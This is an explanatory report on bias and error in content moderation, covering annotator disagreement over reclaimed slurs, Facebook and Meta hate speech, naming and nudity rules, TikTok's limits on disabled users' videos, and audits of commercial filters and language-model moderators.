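An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if half of all answers are "yes", two people answering at random will disagree on 50% of posts. If real annotators disagree on 40%, alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

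| Question | N-word | Anti-gay slur | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Should software report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should software report it if the author doesn't? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Overall, including three other questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

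Agreement was very low even on whether software should report the post, the question closest to a moderation decision. For comparison, alpha for the hate speech task in Santy and colleagues' study was 0.34 among Black volunteers and 0.44 among white volunteers. But those posts were not selected for containing slurs, so many were probably easier to judge.

Personal history accounts for some of the disagreement. One trans interviewee, though part of the LGBTQ community, did not reclaim the anti-gay slur and thought it belonged to gay men who are not trans. Two annotators also disagreed about a tweet that described women wanting "a lemonade moment". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé, and the other thought it was nonsense.

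Other causes of disagreement had little to do with the community's attitudes. The annotators had no training and some were not native English speakers. In some posts "bitch" meant a dog, or the anti-gay slur was British slang for a cigarette. Alpha can also be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If annotators wanted software to report almost every use of the n-word by outsiders, the few exceptions could push alpha to zero or below despite broad agreement. The results can't show how divided each community is as a whole, because there were so few annotators and all were recruited through AI networks.

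The annotators' answers also depended on who they imagined had written the post, which Perspective cannot take into account. Chance and colleagues compared its "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted software to report it. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 if the annotators assumed that the author was not Black, but 0.42 if they assumed that the author was. Perspective scored all 100 n-word posts at 0.40 or higher. For "bitch", the average difference was 0.22 if the annotators assumed that the author was not a woman, and 0.18 if they assumed that the author was. These comparisons are rough because Perspective's scores don't directly measure how many people would object.

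*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports an experiment in which 104 annotators rated the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. The researchers wrote 30 posts and recruited some people with direct experience of the topic and some without. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Before rating, some annotators had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own lives, which the software turned into a personal story for them to consult as they worked. These annotators gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they agreed with one another less than the others did. The conversation may have reminded them of relevant experience, or it may have led them to think the researchers hoped they would find harm.

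Larger datasets also show that identity explains only some disagreement. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) analysed four such datasets in *Are we chasing ghosts?* and found that annotators' gender and race consistently helped explain why opinions split into opposing camps. But in the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some splits remained however the researchers grouped the annotators. Many datasets have just three to five annotators per comment, too few to show whether a dissenter's view is common in their group.

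Hiring annotators from the affected group can still help. If it raised the share who recognise a reclaimed use from 20% to 60%, a majority vote of five annotators would get the label right 68% of the time instead of 6%. But nearly a third of the labels would still be wrong, and where members of the group disagree about what is acceptable, a majority vote would discard the minority's view. Methods that keep the disagreement avoid that, though the platform still has to decide what to do with the post. Muhumuza and colleagues also warn that the work exposes annotators to repeated abuse of their own community, and call for fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support.

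### How one tool's judgements spread

Researchers often avoid the cost of new labels by using scores from an existing classifier. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, and the others fell into four groups:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To measure or grade the output of language models | 61 |
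| To study online discussion | 50 |
| To filter the text that language models learn from | 29 |

Suppose Perspective gives a high score to a harmless sentence about being gay. A company that uses Perspective to filter training text will delete the sentence, and its language model will be trained on fewer ordinary mentions of gay people. Researchers who use Perspective's scores as labels will train a new classifier to treat the sentence as toxic. If they also use Perspective's scores to test that classifier, it will do better on this sentence than a classifier that scores it correctly.

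Hartmann and colleagues found that influential work on language models used scores from Jigsaw's Perspective. Google and DeepMind reported filtering training text with it. Researchers also used its scores to label RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of text for testing language models, and then to grade models on it. Outsiders can't trace the resulting errors to particular annotators because Jigsaw did not document who they were.

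The survey shows how widely people reused the scores, but it doesn't measure how much bias the reuse added. The amount would depend on the threshold and the kind of text. In the earlier dialect study, Perspective's scores had almost no correlation with AAE in a random sample of tweets, so a filter using those scores might remove little everyday AAE but many posts with particular words.

The standard also changed without notice, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another test.

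Perspective will remain influential after its closure. To allow historical comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Even Chance and colleagues used Detoxify to select posts for their annotators to judge.

LLMs are taking over some of the labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers for detecting hate speech on TikTok, trained on either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 LLM labels. The LLM labels cost a tenth as much in total and produced classifiers that were about as good overall. That is a strong reason to use them, but an overall score doesn't show how the classifiers treat posts that people disagree about. In other projects, an LLM suggests a label and a person checks it. Munir, Mah and colleagues found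 that checkers tend to accept any plausible suggestion, because disagreeing takes more work.

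## What happens when a platform's rules have no category for a person?

Before anyone labels a post or trains a classifier, someone at the platform writes a rule listing the groups it protects. If the rule leaves out a group, even careful annotators will leave it out, and so will a classifier that learns the rule perfectly.

### White men, Black children and female drivers

In June 2017 the newsroom ProPublica published details of the documents Facebook used to train its content reviewers. On one slide, reviewers had to choose which of three groups the hate speech rule protected (female drivers, Black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

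*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) describes the company's list of protected traits: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Reviewers deleted slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack only if every trait that defined the target was on the list. White men were protected because race and sex were both listed. Age wasn't, so Facebook treated Black children as a "subset" of a protected group and gave users more freedom to attack them.

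The table applies this rule to six groups and compares it with a rule that requires only one listed trait. Black women and white supremacists are added examples.

| Group attacked | Listed traits | Unlisted traits | Protected in 2017 (every trait must be listed) | Protected if one listed trait were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | None | Yes | Yes |
| Black women | Race, sex | None | Yes | Yes |
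| Black children | Race | Age | No | Yes |
| Female drivers | Sex | Driving | No | Yes |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion | Extremism | No | Yes |
| White supremacists | Race | Ideology | No | Yes |

Under Facebook's 2017 rule, a user could make a forbidden attack permissible by adding a word that narrowed the target, for example from Black people to Black children. After a terrorist attack in London, the US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and reviewers left his post up. When the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado wrote "All white people are racist", Facebook removed the post and disabled her account for seven days.

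The alternative in the last column would have protected Black children, but it would also have banned attacks on white supremacists. Facebook had left subsets unprotected because some, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive, and it preferred to allow speech when in doubt. That is a fair reason to allow jokes about drivers, but a poor one for a general rule that also permits attacks on children.

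Facebook responded to the article by adding age to its list. But it kept the rule about subsets, so it still allowed attacks on poor children or Indian taxi drivers, according to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, published later that year.

The rule had changed again by October 2026. Meta's *Hateful conduct* treats age as protected when it appears together with another protected trait, which covers Black children. It also gives "some protections" to unlisted traits such as occupation when they appear with a protected trait, but doesn't specify how much. However, its ban on the most severe attacks has an exception for people "representing less than half of a group". Meta presumably means phrases like "some Muslims", but read literally, the exception would also remove this protection from Black children, since most Black people are adults.

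### Fair by race, fair by gender

The 2017 rule did cover Black women, since it listed both race and sex. A tool that enforces such a rule can still fail them, and the usual checks may not reveal the failure.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this general problem intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it had hired since 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off its newest workers first. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though those women were white, and it would not let the plaintiffs combine a sex claim with a race claim. Crenshaw argued that the law recognised Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

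The same thing can happen in an audit of a moderation tool. These invented figures give the number of harmless posts and how many of them a tool wrongly removed.

| Authors | Harmless posts | Wrongly removed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Black men | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| White women | 9,000 | 165 | 1.8% |
| White men | 9,000 | 195 | 2.2% |
| All Black users | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
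| All white users | 18,000 | 360 | 2.0% |
| All women | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| All men | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

Black women have harmless posts removed at seven times the rate of Black men and almost twice the rate of white women. But an auditor who compared Black users with white users, and then women with men, would find no difference.

The obvious remedy is to check every combination of traits, but that leaves few posts in each group. If the auditor had only 200 harmless posts by Black women, a rate of 3.5% would mean seven wrongful removals, compared with four at the average rate. Chance could easily produce that difference. Adding religion, disability or sexual orientation would make the groups smaller still.

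### Treating unequal insults alike

Facebook's list named race rather than Black people, so it protected every race equally. The company knew that people did not judge insults this way. In notes from a policy meeting, Facebook (2019) reported finding that people considered "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross". Both statements broke the rule as attacks based on gender.

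In 2019 Facebook asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform, according to internal documents that The Washington Post obtained in 2021. Five of the ten posts they rated worst attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected executives to worry about conservative opinion, so they also travelled to Southern states to get the views of white conservatives, who largely agreed about which posts were worst.

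Facebook's software mostly caught hate speech aimed at white people and men. According to a document from April 2020, expressions of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at these groups made up about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal.

The figure is striking but rough. It groups white people and men together, and the period it covers is unclear. It describes the targets of the posts, so it can't show whose posts or accounts Facebook removed. It also doesn't prove that the software made mistakes. "Men are pigs" broke the rule, and comments like it were common, so software that enforced the rule accurately would have removed many of them.

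Slurs were a harder problem because Facebook's software couldn't reliably distinguish hostile uses from uses among members of a group. To avoid over-moderation, Facebook did not let the software delete many slurs automatically, which left more hostile slurs online.

The rule's literal definition of an attack had a similar effect. ProPublica's 2017 follow-up described a photo of a Black man with a fried chicken bucket on his head, with a caption about food stamps in mock dialect. Facebook left it up because it contained no specific attack on a protected group. But it removed a reader's exasperated post about racial inequality, which said "White people are the fucking most". Someone who knew the rules could therefore express contempt for Black people through a stereotype without having the post removed.

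The law professor Danielle Citron told Angwin and Grassegger that such color-blind rules "protect the people who least need it". On this view, rules that handle an insult the same way whoever it targets treat people unequally, because the insult does more damage to someone whose group already faces discrimination or violence.

Facebook had serious reasons for neutrality, though. Monika Bickert, its head of policy, said it wanted consistent standards for a global community whose members disagree about what is acceptable. Christians are a large majority in Brazil and a small minority in Pakistan, so a company that protected only minorities would need a different list of protected groups for each country, and would have to decide who belonged on it. People also have an interest in knowing that the rule they must obey protects them too. A post on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog objected to Facebook's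 later revision for the same reason, because it openly treated comparable speech differently according to the race or sex of the target.

In December 2019, Facebook's researchers proposed that the company's moderation software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black, Jewish, LGBTQ and Muslim people, and people of mixed race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else to human moderators. The researchers hoped to add other groups later. But at first the software would no longer have deleted other hateful comments against Mexicans or women, although posts about each group were among the ten rated worst.

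Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, the vice president for public policy, warned of objections from "conservative partners". Facebook's spokesman gave a different reason, saying the full plan would have reduced automated removals of speech such as contempt for multiracial people. That example seems to contradict the plan, which listed people of mixed race, unless the plan would also have stopped treating expressions of contempt as a kind of attack.

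The executives did agree to stop the automatic deletion of comments about white people, men and Americans. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, described this as the early stage of an overhaul meant to improve detection of the worst posts. By then, Facebook was deleting about 10,000 fewer posts a day, but deleting fewer insults to men does not by itself help find more racist posts.

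The survey suggests a compromise that was not in the proposal. If people with very different politics agree on which attacks are worst, a company could direct its software at those attacks, whoever the target is, and leave mild insults to user reports. It would still remove more attacks on minorities, if those are the groups people attack most viciously, but it would not need a list of favoured groups.

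Outsiders could not weigh these options at the time. Facebook told Laura Murphy, who led a civil rights audit of the company, that it did not record which groups were targeted by hate speech. After the documents came out, she said the company had clearly collected some of this data.

### Names that looked fake

Some people fall outside a platform's categories even when its rules never mention a social group. Facebook began as a network for college students and required real names, which helped set it apart from MySpace. The requirement makes impersonation and anonymous abuse harder, but someone has to decide which names are real.

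In September 2014 Facebook suspended the accounts of drag performers in San Francisco who used their stage names. Chris Cox, then its chief product officer, apologised on 1 October and said that one person had reported several hundred such accounts as fake. He said nobody had noticed the pattern because Facebook received several hundred thousand reports of fake names a week, 99% of which concerned bad actors. Even at that rate, thousands of reports a week would have concerned people doing nothing wrong.

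Native American users had the same trouble with names they were born with. Facebook locked out Shane Creepingbear, a member of the Kiowa Tribe, on Columbus Day in 2014, and Dana Lone Hill, who is Lakota, a few months later. A surname made of ordinary English words can look like a joke to someone who expects a surname like Miller.

Facebook let users prove their names with documents, which eventually worked for Lone Hill. Documents worked less well for a transgender person whose papers still showed a former name, or for a drag performer whose friends knew her by a name that wasn't on any document. Cox said the policy had never required legal names, only the name a person uses in real life. But a reviewer can check a driving licence much more easily than the name someone's friends use.

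In December 2015 Facebook began testing a form that asked people who reported a name to give a reason. It also let the reported user explain special circumstances, such as being transgender or belonging to an ethnic minority. Facebook kept its rule on names, though the new form probably reduced careless reports. People with unusual names still had to explain themselves to Facebook, which accepted other people's names without question.

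### Nudity rules for two sexes

Meta's nudity rule bans most images of "female nipples" and allows male ones, so a reviewer has to decide the sex of the person in the picture. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerned an American couple, both transgender and non-binary, who posted two bare-chested photographs on Instagram, with their nipples covered by tape in one and by hands in the other. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards one partner's chest surgery.

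Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation, not nudity. The public rule banned posts that offered or asked for sex in a suggestive way. The internal instructions were much broader. Under them, a link to an outside payment page counted as an offer, and a female breast covered by hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. A fundraiser for surgery could therefore be treated as an offer of sex, and covering the breasts, which satisfied the nudity rule, helped to break the solicitation rule.

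Both posts had passed several reviews before Meta removed them. Software initially rated the 2021 photograph as unlikely to break a rule. Three users reported it and human reviewers cleared it. After a fourth report, another reviewer took it down. Automated systems kept sending the 2022 photograph back to reviewers, who cleared it twice and removed it the third time.

Posts that people or classifiers keep flagging are more likely to be removed by mistake, because a decision to keep a post up doesn't prevent another review after the next report. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly removing a post, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of four reviewers would remove it would be 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

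Meta had instructions for people outside its two categories. It told reviewers to allow nipples in an "explicitly" non-binary or female-to-male transgender context, and otherwise to "default to female nudity" for anyone who looked female. Transgender women who had had breast surgery could show their nipples only if there was scarring over them. The same picture could therefore be acceptable from a non-binary person and forbidden from a woman, and reviewers had to work out sex, gender identity and surgical history in very little time. Most of this guidance was not public, so users couldn't tell which rule would apply to their bodies. Philosophers have a related term, hermeneutical injustice, for the harm people suffer when the available concepts don't fit their experience.

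Meta restored the posts after the Board took up the cases, and said that neither had broken its rules. The Board asked Meta for a nudity policy that doesn't discriminate by sex or gender identity, but its members disagreed about what that required. Some wanted the same rule for all bodies. Others agreed in principle, but doubted that Meta could ignore sex and still stop people from sharing intimate images without consent, an abuse whose victims are mostly women. A third view was that human rights law allows distinctions by sex when they have a reasonable basis and a legitimate aim.

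Meta's rules still made this distinction in November 2026. Its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy bans visible female nipples, with exceptions for breastfeeding, protest and some other cases. Meta shows images connected with gender confirmation surgery only to adults, behind a label. It also has an unpublished exception for some images of bare-chested Indigenous women. The Board has asked Meta to publish this exception, and Meta replied that it would assess whether that was feasible.

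### Hidden for their own protection

In 2019, TikTok had a moderation category for disabled people and used it to limit how many people saw their videos. Köver and Reuter (2019) obtained the company's instructions for moderators and reported on them in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. The instructions covered anyone "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition", and gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples.

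Moderators marked such a video "Risk 4", which made it visible only in the country where the user had uploaded it. A video uploaded in Germany could then reach about 5.5 million people instead of a billion. TikTok placed further limits on users it considered especially vulnerable. Moderators reviewed their videos after 6,000 to 10,000 views and added a second mark, which kept the videos out of the main recommendation feed once they passed a certain number of views. Moderators had about half a minute to judge from a 15-second video whether a user was autistic.

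TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" and automatically capped the reach of their videos, whatever they contained. Some used hashtags such as #disability. Others were fat, and a striking number displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

TikTok told the reporters that it had meant to reduce bullying, had never intended the approach to be permanent, and had since replaced it. The risk of bullying was real. After two of her dance videos became popular, Annika, a 21-year-old on the list, received comments telling her to kill herself. But the videos also brought her thousands of followers, some of whom saw her as a role model. She said their support had made her stronger, but TikTok never asked her whether it mattered more to her than the abuse.

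Limiting her audience also did nothing to the people who wrote the comments. TikTok could have acted against them or made the limit optional. A source at the company said that moderators had repeatedly objected to the policy and that managers in China had dismissed their complaints. The documents show that the policy existed until at least September 2019, but not how many videos it affected.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

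On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rule and renamed it "hateful conduct". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would remove restrictions on topics like immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*).

Some of the changes applied to every group. Meta deleted its list of banned expressions of hate and dismissal, such as "I hate" and "I don't like", and its ban on denying that a group exists. In the rule's introduction, Meta still promises to remove contempt and disgust, so it is unclear how a reviewer should now treat "boys are gross". Meta kept its bans on slurs, on comparing people to animals, and on several historical stereotypes. It also kept its ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment, but moved it to another part of the text. Schneider mistakenly lists that comparison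 among the attacks Meta now allows.

Other changes concerned gender and sexual orientation in particular.

| Kind of statement | General rule since January 2025 | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a group mentally ill or abnormal | Banned | Allowed when based on gender or sexual orientation |
| Arguing for a group's exclusion from jobs | Banned | Allowed for military, police and teaching jobs when based on gender, or on sexual orientation if the argument is religious |
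| Arguing for a group's exclusion from spaces | Banned | Allowed by sex or gender for places such as bathrooms, sports leagues and certain schools |

Meta also deleted its explicit ban on calling transgender or non-binary people "it", and on describing women as household objects or property.

Meta's exception lets users call gay people mentally ill, although saying the same of Muslims breaks the rule. The wording also lets users say it of straight people, but hardly anyone does, and Meta's stated reason for the exception is "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". In 2020 critics had accused Facebook of abandoning neutrality to protect minorities, but this exception gives gay and transgender people less protection than other minorities.

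Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for sports and bathrooms, because legislatures are debating them and a ban on calls for exclusion could silence one side. It does less to justify the exception for claims of mental illness, since people can argue about who should compete in women's races without calling anyone insane. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, said the changes abandoned the norms of content moderation.

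In April 2025 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta study the effects on LGBTQ people and drop the word "transgenderism", which many transgender people consider a slight because it presents their identity as an ideology. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and would consider both requests, according to its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025). The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* (2026) reported that Meta was still "assessing feasibility" in March 2026. The word was still in the rule in October.

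Changing a rule also changes the error rates of the software that enforces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts attacking LGBTQ people broke the old rule and a classifier missed 200 of them, a false negative rate of 20%. If the new rule permits 150 of the missed posts and none of those the classifier caught, 850 violating posts remain, and the classifier misses 50 of them. The false negative rate falls to about 6%, although the classifier is the same and all 200 missed posts are still online.

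## Do current commercial filters and language models make the same errors?

The newest language models mostly avoid one error found in commercial filters. In 2024, commercial filters still gave harmless sentences about gay people higher scores than the same sentences about straight people. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026) found little sign of such gaps in four language models. But those models still had trouble with reclaimed slurs, and two of them often missed hateful statements about women that they caught when the target was another group.

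All of these results come from tests on collected or invented text, so they can't show how many users lost a post.

### Five commercial services in 2024

A website that can't build its own classifier can buy moderation scores from a cloud company. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services between March and August 2024. OpenAI's model dated from March 2023 and Google's from August 2023, while Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose their models' dates.

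The table gives error rates on two of the study's four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit, while the abuse in SBIC is often implied, for example through a stereotype.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: abuse missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
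| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service flagged at least half of the harmless posts in both datasets. Perspective looks excellent on Civil Comments, but its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset, and Perspective did much worse on SBIC.

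Some of these errors come from where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, a dataset partly written by a language model, Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless statements but missed 75% of hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.83, which means it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more of the hateful statements.

The most extreme result was for ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Google's service classed 385 of the 400 statements as toxic, though only half were, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also flagged a very large share of harmless statements about disabled people.

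How the researchers read the scores may explain part of this. Google's service also scores neutral topics, including "Religion & belief" and "Health". Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant, and their list of categories includes both topics. If they counted these, a correct "religion" label would have looked like a finding of hate. This would also help explain why Google's service showed no large bias when they swapped "Muslim" for "Christian", a result that puzzled them. Both words name a religion, so both would have scored high.

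The swaps gave clearer evidence about LGBTQ terms, which raised the scores of otherwise identical sentences in every service. The average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+", on a scale from 0 to 1. Dixon and colleagues had found the same error in early versions of Jigsaw's classifier. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall, while Amazon's showed the most against Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences.

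Other minority terms did not follow this pattern. Latinx terms often scored lower than "white", and Asian terms showed little bias against them. These are average scores from the five services for one sentence:

| Sentence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 |
| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 |
| Being Christian is fun | 0.36 |
| Being White is fun | 0.33 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 |
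| Being Latinx is fun | 0.24 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 |
| Being Male is fun | 0.18 |

Low scores can also be bad for a group. The services missed more of the hate aimed at Latino and Asian people, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little of it, which would explain the misses. A small gap between two terms also doesn't mean that a service treats either as neutral. "Black" scored slightly lower than "White" here, but both scored well above "Male".

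The researchers also read 928 posts that the services had flagged but the dataset had labelled harmless. Between 6% and 9% of each service's errors were counter-speech, in which someone quotes or answers abuse to oppose it. In up to 10%, the author was reclaiming a slur. But the researchers thought that between 2% and 13% of the posts were hateful and that the dataset's label was wrong.

### When the over-flagged group is white people or men

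Proebsting and colleagues also measured errors for groups that audits often use only as a baseline, such as white people, men and Christians. They combined five existing datasets with two new ones, made from summaries of films and television episodes. They assumed that a filter should pass the summary of anything rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder.

They tested three of the same services (Google's, OpenAI's and Perspective) and two language models. The language models were Anthropic's Claude, with a moderation prompt the company had published, and Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama trained for moderation. They collected the summaries in 2024 and cite documentation for the services from the same year, so these results don't describe the companies' 2026 models.

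The table shows the worst-affected group for each tool and the ratio of that group's false positive rate to the overall rate. For Google and Perspective, the ratio compares typical scores instead.

| Tool | Short online comments | Film and TV summaries, and OpenAI's test data |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBTQ people, 1.6 | Men, 1.2 |
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.2 | Non-Christian religions, 3.6 |
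| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.2 | Men, 5.1 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.3 | Non-Christian religions, 2.4 |
| Claude | White people, 2.0 | Men, 3.0 |

Llama Guard over-flagged comments about both white and non-white people, so its errors did not simply favour one race. Any comment that mentions race may resemble the racial arguments the model learned to flag.

The result for men is less certain. Claude flagged about 25% of the harmless texts about men in the second column, compared with 8% of all harmless texts. But nearly half of the texts about men came from a dataset that OpenAI built to test its own filter, compared with about an eighth of those about women. The texts in that dataset are probably harder to judge than a film summary, which would inflate the ratio for men.

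The bias against non-Christian religions was the most consistent. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of mentioning each group from the effects of mentioning other groups and of the text's length and type. Converted into odds, the results show that mentioning a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about three for OpenAI, four for Claude and five for Llama Guard. The category combines all non-Christian religions, so the results don't show whether Muslims, Jews or others fared worst.

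The tools differed more on Dixon and colleagues' templates. The ratio for LGBTQ terms was 3.6 for both Perspective and OpenAI's filter, but only 0.9 for Llama Guard and 0.7 for Claude. The two language models had apparently avoided the best-known version of the bias, but Claude had a different one, with a ratio of 5.2 for "white" terms. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar templates, and the filter's ratio was close to zero for most groups other than LGBTQ people.

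These ratios also depend on which texts count as harmless. The researchers read 50 comments counted as wrongly flagged by OpenAI's filter and found biased speech against a named group in 23 of them. For Llama Guard, they found it in 18 of 50. A stricter annotator might have labelled some of these comments hateful, in which case the filters were right to flag them.

### Reclaimed slurs

Identity terms are a fairly easy test because hardly anyone thinks "I am a gay man" should be removed. Reclaimed slurs are harder, since the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another.

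Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, removed the slur from each to make 109 templates, and filled the gap with each of eight terms, including "queer" and "sissy". Six gender-queer annotators shared the work of judging the resulting posts. They called 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% if the author didn't.

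The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing tweets that the open-source classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. The test's error rates therefore don't apply to everyday posts by gender-queer people.

For posts by members of the group, GPT-3.5's precision was 18%, little better than the roughly 16% that flagging every post would have given. These figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless posts. The other two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also had low precision, as did Perspective and Detoxify.

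The specific slur in a post affected the language models' scores more than it affected the annotators' judgements. It accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

Telling the models that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding four worked examples, each with an explanation, helped more. Llama 2's precision rose from 19% to 40%, meaning six in ten of its flags were still wrong, and the share of harmful posts it caught fell from 90% to 78%.

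Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, where none had an F1 above 0.24. The published figures imply that only 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and when harmful posts are so rare, false alarms easily outnumber correct flags and pull F1 down. In *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article from the researchers' own institute, Cohen takes the scores to mean that the models were sometimes right less than 24% of the time, but F1 doesn't measure how often a model is right.

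The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this subset. That error rate would make a filter useless to the people whose posts it screens, but it is a lower share than in the whole test. Clear signs of who was speaking therefore seem to have made wrongful flags less common, even though F1 fell.

### Newer moderation models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were already old when the study came out. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer models, though these still date from about 2024. They compared four moderation tools with four general models, using Perspective as a baseline, on the 300 posts from the IYKYK study, in which Black, LGBTQ and women annotators had judged slurs reclaimed by their own communities.

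| Moderation tool | General model | How the tool applies a policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o | Scores the post in fixed categories |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Checks the post against 14 defined hazards |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 9B | Estimates the chance that the post breaks a written policy |
| The Allen Institute's WildGuard | WildLlama 7B | Says whether a request is harmful, without naming a category |

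The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each tool agreed with the annotators' majority vote. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, luck can move kappa by about 0.2 in either direction. The n-word results are therefore consistent with guessing, and the negative scores don't show that the tools systematically reversed the annotators' judgements.

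Chance and Chang conclude that the errors fall disproportionately on Black users. The tools did perform worst on the n-word, but the annotators may be part of the reason. The audit's labels are the annotators' majority votes on what kind of reclaimed use, if any, a post contained, and the annotators agreed on this even less for the n-word than for "bitch". When annotators barely agree with one another, no tool can closely match their majority vote on every slur.

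Training a model for moderation didn't reliably help. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but WildGuard did worse than WildLlama, and the other two pairs were close.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Its accuracy of 37% implies that it passed only about a dozen of the 300 posts, all of which the annotators had called derogatory. A social network that relied on it would remove all of this friendly speech. But the Allen Institute designed WildGuard mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not tweets. Chance and Chang also had to treat "harmful" as equivalent to "derogatory", because WildGuard doesn't classify posts as derogatory.

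Llama Guard 3 has the same translation problem, though its written policy makes the error easier to see. The policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. An affectionate use of a slur does neither, so the policy, read literally, would allow it, but the model misapplied the policy and classified both reclaimed and derogatory uses as hate.

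### Adding a definition to the policy

A platform that uses a language model can try to correct such an error by rewriting the model's instructions. Chance and Chang tried this with the six tools whose instructions they could change, which excluded Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as they had set them up.

Google's standard hate speech policy for ShieldGemma prohibits racial slurs, among other things, but allows positive references to a protected group. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement.

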